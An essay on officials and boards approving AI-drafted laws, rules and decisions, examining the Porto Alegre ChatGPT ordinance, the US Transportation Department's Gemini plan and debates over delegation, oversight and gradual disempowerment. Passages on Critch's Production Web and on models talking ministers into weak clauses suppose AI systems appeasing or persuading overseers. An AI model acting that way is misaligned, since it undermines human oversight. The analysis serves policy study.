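# Leaders signing off on AI-drafted laws, policies and corporate decisions they cannot fully review

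## What signing off means, and how AI drafts reach the signer

Laws, regulations, government reports and corporate strategies become official when a person or body with the legal power to adopt them does so. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models, which are programs that generate text from written instructions, have written some of these documents in whole or in part. The minister, legislator, agency head or company director who approves such a document may not know how it was written, and may not have read all of it. Some commentators regard this as ordinary delegation, since ministers have always signed papers that their staff wrote. Others expect approval to become an empty formality, or see a step towards doing without the human decision-maker altogether. This debate is about leaders approving whole laws, rules and plans. Automated decisions about individuals,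 such as a benefit claim or a visa, raise different questions and have their own literature.

### The Porto Alegre ordinance

An early and unusually well documented case comes from Porto Alegre, a city of 1.3 million people in southern Brazil. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, one of 36 city councillors, wanted to stop the municipal water and sewage department (DMAE) from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He typed one sentence into ChatGPT, asking for a municipal bill, originating in the legislature and not the executive, that would ban the charge. ChatGPT produced eight articles and a written justification. Rosário filed the text unchanged without telling his colleagues where it came from. He revealed how he had written it only after the council had approved the bill unanimously and the mayor had signed it. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Independent,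 that if he had revealed this earlier, "the proposal certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

Press reports differ on the length of the ChatGPT prompt. *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (Singh, 2023) gives 49 words. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289 characters, and The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which retells a Washington Post story, gives 250. The city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre) later published the full prompt. It has 49 words and 287 characters with spaces, so Singh's count is exact, Global Voices' is off by two, and 250 is a rough figure.

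News reports differ on when the council voted. Jeantet and Savarese's early Associated Press story, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, placed the vote in the week of 20 November, the week before Rosário's announcement. A later version of the agency's story, the Jamaica Gleaner's *Brazilian city enacts law that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023), moved it to October. October is right: councillors signed the bill's final wording, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), between 20 and 26 October. The mayor signed the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023) on 23 November, and the law took effect on publication. Rosário made his announcement six days later. The early story seems to have confused the vote with the mayor's signature.

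Most retellings make a more consequential error about what the councillors voted on. Like a Wall Street Journal story that To Vima republished, they say Rosário put the bill to the vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it. The bill filed on 7 June was ChatGPT's text, but on 23 June the council's legislative drafting section, the staff who put bills into proper legal form, rewrote it, and their version became law. They turned ChatGPT's free-standing law into a new article of a 1987 law, replaced "owner of the property" with "user of the service", and cut an article that let the department issue supplementary rules.

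The law's substance is still mostly ChatGPT's. Rosário's prompt contained only one rule, the ban on charging. The enacted law also requires the user to report the theft at once, gives the department 30 days to install a new meter, waives the water tariff for the unmetered period if the department misses that deadline, and lets the department charge a user who was provably negligent. ChatGPT added all of these provisions, and they survived the redrafting.

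According to the council's account, ChatGPT's justification for the bill broke off mid-sentence because the free version of the program limited the length of its answers. The drafting section noticed this after Rosário had missed it. His office then had ChatGPT write a complete version, which the section left unchanged.

### Sign-off, authority and approval

*Sign-off* is the formal act, whether a signature, a vote or an assent, by which an authorised person makes a draft binding or official. The *signer* is whoever performs it. Porto Alegre's water-meter bill needed two sign-offs, the council's vote and the mayor's signature. A *review chain* is the people and steps between a draft and its sign-off, each of which is supposed to catch errors. The bill's chain consisted of the drafting section, the council's legal office and the committee on constitution and justice (Câmara Municipal de Porto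 Alegre, *Parecer CCJ*, 2023).

*Formal authority* is the legal right to decide. *Real authority* is actual control over what is decided, and it depends on who holds the information. One person can have formal authority while another has real authority. For example, a minister has the right to set a safety limit, but if only one engineer in the ministry understands the limit, the minister will usually approve the engineer's figure.

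I think Rosário controlled what went into Porto Alegre's water-meter bill, even though most of its provisions came from ChatGPT. He read the tariff waiver, understood it and liked it. "I thought it was a good idea, and I kept it," he said, as Global Voices reported. Someone who understands a clause and is free to strike it out has control over it, wherever the idea came from. The 30-day deadline is a harder case. Rosário told the Wall Street Journal that he had no idea where ChatGPT had got the figure, and the water department had not replied to his request for help with the bill. So he controlled whether the deadline went in, but had little information on whether the department could meet it.

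*Nominal approval* is sign-off that the law still requires but that no longer affects the outcome. For example, a minister might receive forty regulations every Friday and sign them all, and would have signed them even if an official had slipped in a clause the minister hated. Nominal approval is hard to observe from outside because it depends on what the signer would have done with a different draft. In Porto Alegre, the enacted text runs to fewer than 200 words, so any councillor could have read it in a minute. Sparing theft victims from having to pay a bill would have been popular, and Rosário picked the subject because it was dull and would pass easily. The thirty-six councillors would have passed it whether or not they were paying attention, so their unanimous vote doesn't show whether their approval was nominal.

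*Formal removal* is a change to law or rules after which no human has to sign off. The council could, for example, amend its rules so that a schedule of meter charges takes effect as soon as the department's software publishes it, with no vote or signature. Formal removal is harder to reverse than nominal approval. A minister who has signed everything for years can still refuse to sign the next document, but once the sign-off step is removed, someone must persuade a legislature to restore it.

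### What the signer receives

"AI-drafted" covers several kinds of paper, and they go wrong in different ways. A signer may receive any of these:

- A full draft, as in Porto Alegre. Everything that will bind anyone is on the page, so a signer with enough time and knowledge can find the faults in it. Omissions are harder to spot.
- A summary of material that other people wrote, such as a two-page digest of several thousand public comments on a proposed rule. The signer cannot judge the digest without going back to the comments, which is the work that the digest was meant to save.
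- A recommendation, for instance a list of regulations to repeal. Here the model has already done the weighing, and the signer sees the options that survived it.
- Draft reasons for a decision that somebody has already recommended. The decision may be perfectly sound while the reasons are ones that nobody involved actually had.

Draft reasons get the least attention of the four, perhaps because they look like mere presentation. They matter because courts, legislatures and the public rely on stated reasons to tell whether an official thought about the matter. In a mild example from Porto Alegre, ChatGPT's justification for a bill included a warning about owners left without drinking water for long periods, a concern absent from Rosário's prompt. The justification went forward with the bill as the councillor's own argument.

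A department may send the signer a draft rule, a summary of the objections to it, a recommendation to proceed and a statement of reasons, all written by the same model. The summary is then not an independent check on the draft.

### The arithmetic of reading

A signer can easily read 200 words, but a document of 1,000 pages at 500 words a page has 500,000. Suppose the signer reads 250 words a minute without a break, a comfortable pace for ordinary prose but an optimistic one for legal text. Suppose also that the signer works 60 hours a week and has ten of them left for reading after meetings, travel and public duties.

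Rosário said that ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write the Porto Alegre draft. Its eight articles and truncated justification come to about 420 words in Portuguese, or roughly 28 words a second from a free chatbot in mid-2023.

| Task, for a 500,000-word document | Time |
|---|---|
| Model writes it from start to finish at 28 words a second | about 5 hours |
| Model writes it as 20 chapters at once | about 15 minutes |
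| Signer reads it once at 250 words a minute | about 33 hours |
| Staff check one reference a page at 10 minutes each | about 167 hours |

A signer who reads for ten hours a week needs more than three weeks to read the draft once, even if they read nothing else. A single copy of the model writes nearly seven times as fast as the signer reads. Splitting the job among several copies widens the gap, and the signer cannot split the reading without handing part of it to someone else.

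The last row is probably the most important. It estimates the time and skill needed to check a draft, compared with producing it. By reading a page, the signer can judge whether it makes sense, but not whether the study in the third paragraph exists, whether the statute still reads as quoted, or whether the 30-day deadline is feasible. The ten minutes are my assumption. A specialist might need two minutes for an easy reference and a day for a hard one, but checking is far slower than writing under any plausible estimate.

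Ministers could not read everything in 1980 either. But people had to write the documents, which limited how much there was to read, and the writers usually knew the subject and could answer questions about it. The arithmetic shows that the signer's own reading cannot make sign-off on a long document meaningful. It doesn't prove that sign-off on AI drafts is empty, but its meaning has to come from the review chain.

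Porto Alegre's review chain caught the broken sentence, but it also took up most of the time. The Wall Street Journal compared ChatGPT's 15 seconds with the several days Rosário's six-person team would have needed to write the draft. The bill took 169 days to get from filing to the mayor's signature, so saving several days on drafting is useful but hardly transformative. The larger savings are in the review itself, and an American department has been looking for them there.

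### The US Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its own version of Gemini, Google's language model, to write federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. The report drew on departmental records, notes of a leadership meeting and interviews with six staff members. Most of the sourcing is anonymous, and some claims are better supported than others.

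The plan became known inside the department in December 2025, at a demonstration for more than 100 employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers. One person who attended said the presenter told them that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and that staff would do the rest. Two others remembered him claiming that it could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. He asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords, and Gemini generated something resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it wants to make. One staff member noticed that it appeared to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

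That omission fits with the presenter's reported remark that most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules is "word salad". Federal law requires US agencies to base their rules on reasoned decision-making, and the preamble is the main place where an agency explains its reasoning. If one staff member's recollection is accurate, the demonstration produced draft reasons for a rule that did not yet exist.

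Three people said the presenter showed little concern about invented or mistaken text, since staff would be there to catch it. One employee took the message to be that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Staff objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, existing statutes and case law, and that a proofreader without it will miss important errors.

The strongest evidence comes from notes of the January leadership meeting, which ProPublica saw. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules before publication. He said it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft out of Gemini. He also said the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough."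 He added that the department was "flooding the zone" and that President Trump was very excited about the initiative.

The 30-day figure matters more than the 20-minute one. Writing and revising a complex federal rule can take months or years, and little of that time is spent typing. If everything up to White House review has to fit into a month, agencies have to shorten the engineering analysis, legal research and internal debate as well as the drafting, and signers rely on the information those steps produce. The volume of drafts adds to the problem. If a proposed rule runs to 100 pages, a signer who reads for ten hours a week at the speed above can finish three a week, while Gemini, at 20 minutes a draft, can generate three in an hour.

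It also matters that a general counsel set this standard. General counsels normally review drafts near the end of the process, and part of their job is to say when one will not survive in court. When the general counsel announces in advance that "good enough" will do, everyone lower in the review chain has less reason to hold a draft back. The department also has fewer people to review drafts. Federal data show that its workforce, which stood at 57,000 when Trump began his second term, has since shrunk by almost 4,000, and more than 100 of those who left were lawyers.

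Opinion outside the department was divided. Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking" and expected people to get hurt. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. She warned that a lot of words do not necessarily make a good government decision. Other researchers thought the technology could be useful as a closely supervised research assistant.

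How far the plan has gone is less clear. One staff member, briefed by colleagues, said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to extend the practice to other agencies, and two of them doubted Zerzan's claim. "I think it's very much a marketing thing," one said. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Undark's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations*, a republication of the story in February, added no new facts about the unpublished rule. The 30-day target is good evidence of what the department's leadership wanted, but it is no evidence that Gemini can do 80 per cent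 of the work. The only support for that figure is a recollection of a sales pitch.

### Other uses in government and legislatures

The department was following a broader federal push to adopt AI. Agencies had used AI for years to translate documents, analyse data and sort public comments into categories. In April 2025 Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, and the administration repeated the instruction in its AI Action Plan in July. Neither document explicitly called for AI to write regulations.

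A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The Washington Post reported on it in July 2025. The presentation included the line "Writing is automated" and described a program that drafts every submission document for lawyers to edit. Repealing a rule in the United States generally requires a new rulemaking with its own reasons, so the proposal relied on AI drafting for the same purpose as the Transportation plan, at a much larger scale.

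At an AI summit in Northern Virginia in January 2026, Justin Ubert, who runs cybersecurity and operations at the Federal Transit Administration, said that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that humans would eventually fall back into an oversight role, monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". He was one division chief speaking on a conference panel, and no rule has changed because of his remarks. Still, the role he described matches nominal approval fairly closely, and he seems to expect it. Company directors face much the same pressures with their board papers. The few AI systems that hold official posts are a separate matter.

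In legislatures, the documented uses are more modest and come mostly from individual members. Early in 2023 Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, used ChatGPT to write a bill to regulate generative AI. He estimated that it had supplied 70 per cent of what his office needed, "but it didn't get us all the way", as Global Voices quoted him. That is a little below the Transportation presenter's 80 to 90 per cent, and Finegold was describing a finished bill.

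In Porto Alegre, Rosário defended his method by saying that councillors commonly copy the wording of similar laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does the same thing in its own way. His colleagues were angrier about the secrecy than about the copying. João Bosco Vaz, a councillor for the Democratic Labour Party, wanted the law revoked and said Rosário should have talked to the others first. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, at first called the episode a "dangerous precedent", though he conceded that no rule forbade it and worried mainly about more complex laws to come. After reading further, he told the Associated Press that "unfortunately or fortunately, this is going to be a trend".

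## The view that AI drafting is ordinary delegation

Rosário's point that councillors copy other cities' laws anyway is one case of a broader argument that leaders have always signed what other people wrote, so a minister who signs a model's draft is doing nothing new. People who hold this view mostly accept that AI drafts contain errors and that someone has to check them, but they regard this as a familiar management problem that governments and companies already know a good deal about handling.

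### Amateurs and trained officials

In his classic early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy, the German sociologist Max Weber described the political master as an amateur facing trained experts. A minister often arrives with no background in the ministry's subject and leaves within a few years, while the officials who draft the papers have spent their careers on it. Weber thought this came with modern government, which needs more specialised knowledge than any one leader can have. A finance minister who signs a 300-page tax bill relies on the people who drafted it. Courts have long accepted that ministers may make decisions based on a departmental summary.

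Defenders of the practice add that responsibility stays with the signer. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) writes that "managers delegate execution, not accountability". He thinks delegating to an AI system is neither inherently wise nor inherently reckless. Good delegation needs a clear outcome, enough resources, sensible constraints, progress checks and a way to raise problems, none of which requires a human drafter. If an AI-drafted regulation proves unworkable, the minister must answer for it just as if an official had written it.

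But a signer can be accountable in this way without having any control. A minister can lose their job over a clause they had no means of assessing. To establish that the signer still decides, defenders of the delegation view have to show that the signer keeps some real authority.

### A drafter that answers questions

Some who hold this view even expect AI to give leaders more control than they had before. Weber's minister depended on officials partly because there was nobody else to ask. A minister with a language model can ask at any hour what a clause does, why the draft relies on licences instead of a ban, and what the industry will say. They can also have the model write the best case against its own draft, which officials with a stake in a proposal seldom volunteer.

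*AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for "a second opinion". He typically asked what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. The remark set off a debate in Sweden, but this is a fairly cautious use of AI, like consulting an extra adviser while someone else still does the drafting.

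For legislators, the argument is that AI can replace drafting help from groups with their own interests. Legislators with few staff have historically turned to lobbyists and interest groups for drafting, according to *Democracy 2.0*, Next Big Idea Club's digest of a book by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier. In an earlier essay, *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Sanders and Schneier expected AI to help legislators write more intricate laws and so take decisions back from the executive. *Artificial intelligence could make lawmaking better*, from the Platte Institute, a Nebraska think tank, also points to a shortage of staff. It notes that agencies have the resources to draft complex laws, and cites a congressional research report that found a 14 per cent fall in House staff since 2009.

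Staffing may not be the main reason legislators hand decisions over, however. Sanders and Schneier also describe powerful political incentives for Congress to write vaguely and let somebody else make the hard choices. The Platte Institute considers the wish to avoid responsibility a minor reason. If Sanders and Schneier are right about the incentives, a better drafting tool will do little for legislators who want to avoid the decision.

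### Narayanan and Kapoor on supervising AI

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known general account of work under AI that fits the delegation view. Narayanan leads a team evaluating AI agents at Princeton. The essay compares AI to electricity and argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, in ways that institutions can shape. It is about AI and work in general, so applying its ideas to ministers is an extension.

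They predict that as AI takes on more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it and telling it exactly what to do. They compare this to factories, where people once made things by hand and now monitor assembly lines, check quality and deal with breakdowns. In a ministry, the equivalent would be an official who spends less time writing clauses and more time instructing and checking the system that writes them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they added that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough.

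Narayanan restated the position in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divided software work into deciding what to build, executing it (coding and debugging), and delivering it. He argued that AI is shrinking execution, which was perhaps a third of the work, but not the part of delivery that involves understanding the code "deeply enough to be accountable for what you release". He compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

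If lawmaking divides up in the same way, a minister can hand over the drafting and still decide, as long as someone does the work of deciding and of understanding the result. Narayanan is fairly strict about that condition. He warned against using AI systems as black boxes, and against using them for tasks one has not yet mastered, because one's existing skill then fades. He also opposed automating peer review of research, because it would give AI systems control over the direction of the field. In his view, a company that AI owns and runs would be "already dystopian", even if the system did what its makers intended.

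### Ascher on hierarchies

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026), policy counsel at Governing for Impact, likens language models to "law clerks, junior attorneys, and research assistants". The models can review legal and policy literature, set out competing positions, test a proposal by arguing against it, and sharpen prose. Like junior staff, they need supervision. Ascher worries that officials will rubber-stamp the output, trust it because it is well written, lose their own analytical skills, or nudge the model towards the conclusion they want.

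He then says that none of these risks is entirely new and that the problems "may not be solved, but at least they are familiar". They exist to some degree "in every hierarchical workplace", and senior officials have always had to give work to fallible subordinates and manage the consequences.

Ascher, who makes the comparison with staff most carefully, would have agencies use a model only where checking its output takes less effort than doing the work themselves. Other people might use the comparison to defend more ambitious plans, but he says that any proposal to automate the vast majority of a rulemaking task "must be viewed with extreme skepticism", and he names the Department of Transportation's and DOGE's plans as examples.

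### The argument in three premises

1. Leaders kept real authority when they delegated drafting to people.
2. AI drafters resemble human staff in the respects that matter for delegation.
3. Signers and their staff can catch the remaining errors at an acceptable cost.

If all of these hold, a leader who signs AI drafts has about as much real authority as one who signs staff drafts, and ordinary good management is enough.

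### Did leaders keep control over human drafters?

Weber's work gives the delegation view its best historical support, but it also gives a reason to doubt that view. He thought that experts tend to rule the amateurs they serve. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's remark that the "dictatorship of the official is on the advance". One of Weber's examples was Frederick the Great, whose decrees against serfdom failed because Prussian officials treated them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. If leaders had already lost much of their control to their staff, the long history of signing other people's drafts hardly shows that the practice is safe.

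One reply is that a leader never needed to understand every clause. Ministers set the aims, fight over a few points that matter to them, and hear from rival advisers. Weber himself hoped for strong political leaders who could direct the bureaucracy in this way. Another reply is that whatever authority leaders had under human delegation was good enough for working democracies, so AI drafting only has to be no worse. This standard is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that the signer is in control, and their argument then depends on whether a model is really like a member of staff.

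A third reply is that leaders can get a second opinion, though this works better for checking some advisers than others. Ascher notes that language models are strong on widely covered subjects and weak on specific facts, unless somebody supplies the documents. A minister can therefore use one to test a lobbyist's claim about what other countries do. Career officials have the advantage of knowing what is in the department's own files. Rosário could get a 30-day deadline from ChatGPT, but only the water department knew whether it could install a meter in 30 days.

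### Is a model like a member of staff?

The comparison has some merit. One person remarked in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that "a lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns", and few people think that interns remove the legislator from the process. *AI & Humans*, an essay on Schneier's website, finds that Anthropic's lessons from running teams of AI agents sound much like those in classic management texts, starting with the importance of delegation.

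The main objection comes from the law and economics of agency, which study how one person can get another to act faithfully on their behalf. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, finds that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, raise the standard problems of that field. They may have information that their user lacks, they have discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain. Staff raise the same problems, which supports the comparison with them. But Kolt doubts that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. A model does not risk its career by inventing a source, as an official does, and a legislative committee cannot usefully summon it to explain itself.

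Defenders of the delegation view can reply that the incentives should apply to the person who uses the model. The official who submits the draft vouches for it, and a department can discipline that official in the ordinary way. The comparison is then between an official working alone and an official working with a model. I find this convincing when that official has enough time and knowledge to vouch for the text honestly. I find it much less convincing for a department that has cut thousands of staff and hopes to get 80 per cent of its drafting from Gemini.

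The comparison also mixes two kinds of subordinate. Weber's officials know more than the minister, who trusts them because of their training and record, while Ascher's junior attorney knows less than the supervisor, who can check the work instead of trusting it. A minister who signs an AI draft on a subject that nobody nearby understands has neither assurance, because the model lacks the official's record and professional duties and no supervisor knows enough to check the draft.

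### Can people catch the errors cheaply enough?

The main objection to this view comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. They think requiring a human to review and approve every AI decision usually either turns the human into a rubber stamp or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. The law requires this kind of approval for each statute and regulation. They would rely more on auditing, which periodically tests whether a system does its job, and on monitoring, which alerts people when something looks wrong.

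Defenders of the delegation view can accept this and have the review chain do the checking instead of the person who signs. Suppose ten of the 1,000 references in a 1,000-page draft are invented. Checking all of them would take the 167 hours estimated earlier. Checking a random hundred would take about 17 hours and have a chance of roughly 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, of finding at least one invented reference, which is enough to send the draft back. Sampling is much worse at catching a single serious mistake, such as a wrong safety limit in one table, which a one-in-ten sample would miss nine times out of ten.

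Auditing also works best when errors follow a pattern. A minister learns over time that one adviser is sound on law and careless with figures. Narayanan suggests in his keynote that a model's weaknesses are harder to learn. A system that scores 70 per cent might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 per cent of the time, and the usual tests don't distinguish the two. His team measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that for now an AI agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running without close human involvement. Federal rules are high-stakes and Gemini is general-purpose, so by this test the Transportation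 plan needs close human involvement.

Research on overseeing AI agents gives further reason to doubt that checking at the end is enough. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that overseers need to know the system's limits, observe what it does, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents require more than a human in the loop. A draft law is easier to oversee than an agent that is altering data, because it doesn't change while people read it. But a minister who first sees the draft when it is finished has missed most of what these researchers would want them to observe.

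Other critics doubt that questioning a model will stay informative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that people can control advanced AI adequately without first solving alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism rests partly on a prediction that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a model could still talk ministers into bad clauses, because accepting one may not be against a minister's own interests. If the model can make a weak clause sound as good as a strong one, the minister learns little by asking it for reassurance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects more broadly that the essay misses how tremendous the changes from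 superintelligent AI may be.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They concede that this has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product, and better for cars, where a crash is obvious. The harm from a bad regulation is usually hard to trace too, because it may appear years later and have several causes. The department that issued the regulation also cannot lose customers to a competitor, so the pressure to check has to come from courts, legislatures and auditors, who mostly examine a rule after someone has signed it.

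## The view that human approval becomes empty or is removed

Defenders of ordinary delegation count on courts, legislatures and auditors to keep pressure on the signer. Other writers expect those bodies to rely on AI as heavily as the signer does. Some of these writers predict that human sign-off will continue in name only, and others expect it then to be formally removed. People often treat these as one prediction, although the evidence for each is different.

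### Ministers who rely on AI for the whole decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that human approval becomes nominal. It argues that humanity could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. In its account, institutions serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. This need gives taxpayers, officials and soldiers some leverage even where nobody votes, and they would lose it if AI did the work. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

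In government, they expect democratic procedures to continue but mean less. Politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions", but would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and "what the law even is".

A legislator who relies on AI for only one of these things still has some independent basis for judging the draft. Rosário took his wording from ChatGPT, but he chose the subject himself, and the council's drafting section knew the existing law well enough to fit his text into it. A legislator who relied on AI for all three would have nothing to compare the draft with. If the model misdescribed the existing law, the proposal, the text and the explanation would all contain the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it.

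Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that review would help. People can question a human official, but an AI system's workings may be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is checking. A program can look up 1,000 references and list the ten it cannot find, and a clerk who spends ten minutes on each can confirm the list in under two hours. AI makes this review faster, though the clerk won't learn about any reference the program wrongly passed. AI helps much less with checking whether a safety limit is low enough, because the clerk could confirm the program's answer only by redoing the engineering.

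Their account of why leaders would adopt AI is in some tension with their prediction that leaders' approval will become empty. Besides speed and cost, they mention that AI systems, if people control them successfully, don't take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. Such systems would give leaders more real authority. Human officials can ignore orders, as Frederick the Great's did with his decrees against serfdom. Leaders' approval would become empty only if they later lost the ability to tell whether the systems were carrying out their orders. Citizens could lose out much sooner, because the systems would not refuse bad orders as officials and soldiers sometimes do.

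*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument and reports no measurements of its own. It suggests some indicators to track, including the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes, but gives no figures for them. It was retitled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* when it was presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. The paper discloses that its six authors used Claude and ChatGPT models to help with parts of the writing and editing.

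### Danaher on decisions that people cannot follow

Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about who has influence. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), asks whether citizens have to obey decisions that they cannot understand. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how far people can take part. He does not mean machines seizing power. His argument runs:

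1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's scope to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The argument applies even if the decisions get better. Danaher models it on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by the wisest, who might make good decisions for reasons that nobody else could assess.

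Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room, so unrelated products share a shelf. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but they cannot find anything without a route from the software. Danaher thinks knowing the general purpose isn't enough when a government can force people to comply. He thinks those people must also be able to examine the factors that produced the decision, though not every technical detail.

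He doubts that requiring human review would work. Some systems would be too complex for anyone to review, and if only a few specialists could understand the rest, judges, ministers and citizens would defer to the specialists instead. He also doubts that personal AI assistants would solve the problem, a doubt relevant to Kristersson's habit of asking AI for a second opinion. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, the strongest human players were not the best partners, because they second-guessed the computer too often. On this evidence, a minister with an excellent AI adviser might do best by rarely overruling it.

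The chess evidence supports deferring to AI on measurable questions, such as how long it takes to install a water meter, if the AI has good data. Whether a water department should charge theft victims for new meters is partly a question of fairness. The chess evidence gives a minister no reason to defer on that part, because there is no undisputed result, as there is in a chess game, to show that the AI was right.

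Danaher was also writing about systems that mine data, such as software that picks out likely tax evaders. A law drafted by a language model is easier to understand in one respect, because its text is public and a lawyer can read it like any other law. The lawyer still won't know why ChatGPT proposed 30 days instead of 60, but can argue about whether 30 days is right. Danaher's argument applies better to summaries and recommendations, because nobody will debate an objection that the model left out.

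Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems. He grants that they could catch more tax evasion and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He ends pessimistically because he thinks governments may gain these benefits but lose human control and comprehension. Philosophers still treat his article as a central statement of the problem. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, for example, Volkov (2025) takes it as the paradigm of the arguments against rule by algorithm.

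### Critch on company boards

Companies face a similar problem, and their competitors may not wait for them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several versions of a story about a "Production Web". Software firms sell a tool that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, while the automated ones increasingly trade with one another, faster than governments can follow. They still have boards, but the "concerned and overwhelmed Board members" can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm, because their goods are cheap and plentiful. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

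In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do, but both end the same way. Critch therefore blames competitive pressure more than any particular company or program. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. On this account, a director who insists on understanding every decision mostly slows down their own company. Critch thinks each AI system needs to behave well, but companies and governments also have to reduce the competition between them.

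Critch's story could happen even if the AI system really served the company's owners and explained the situation to the board. If each conversation with the directors delays the company, they may tell the system to consult them less. Every board might wish the others would slow down, but not dare to slow down first. The directors would then have chosen to give up real authority while keeping formal authority.

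This is more believable for daily business than for the decisions boards usually make. Boards meet only a few times a year, to approve things like budgets, acquisitions and strategy. A company could automate all its purchasing and still have its directors spend a day on a merger. Critch's story is most convincing if the daily decisions add up to a strategy the board never chose, which can happen in ordinary companies too.

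### From formality to abolition

In the most extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk, and governments deliberately remove humans from some critical processes. One way to get there from nominal approval has four steps:

1. Human approval adds delay.
2. Rivals that skip approval gain an advantage.
3. Somebody overrules the AI, and the result is bad.
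4. The legislature or company drops the approval requirement.

When AI speeds up drafting, human review takes up a larger share of the time needed to make a rule. If a rule takes twelve months to draft and six to review and approve, review is a third of the total. If AI cuts the drafting to a day, review becomes nearly all of it, even though the reviewers work as fast as before. Ubert's remark about humans as a "choke point" reflects this. But a minister can sign a document in a minute. Most of the delay comes from consultation, legal review and checking, so a department in a hurry would cut those and keep the signature.

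The emptier a minister's approval becomes, the less time abolishing it would save, which is a serious difficulty for the prediction that approval will be formally removed. Legislatures are different because they have limited time for debate and voting, so a vote on every measure can hold up their other business.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to competitors that give it up. They think states face similar pressure, because countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind those that hand more power to AI. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory".

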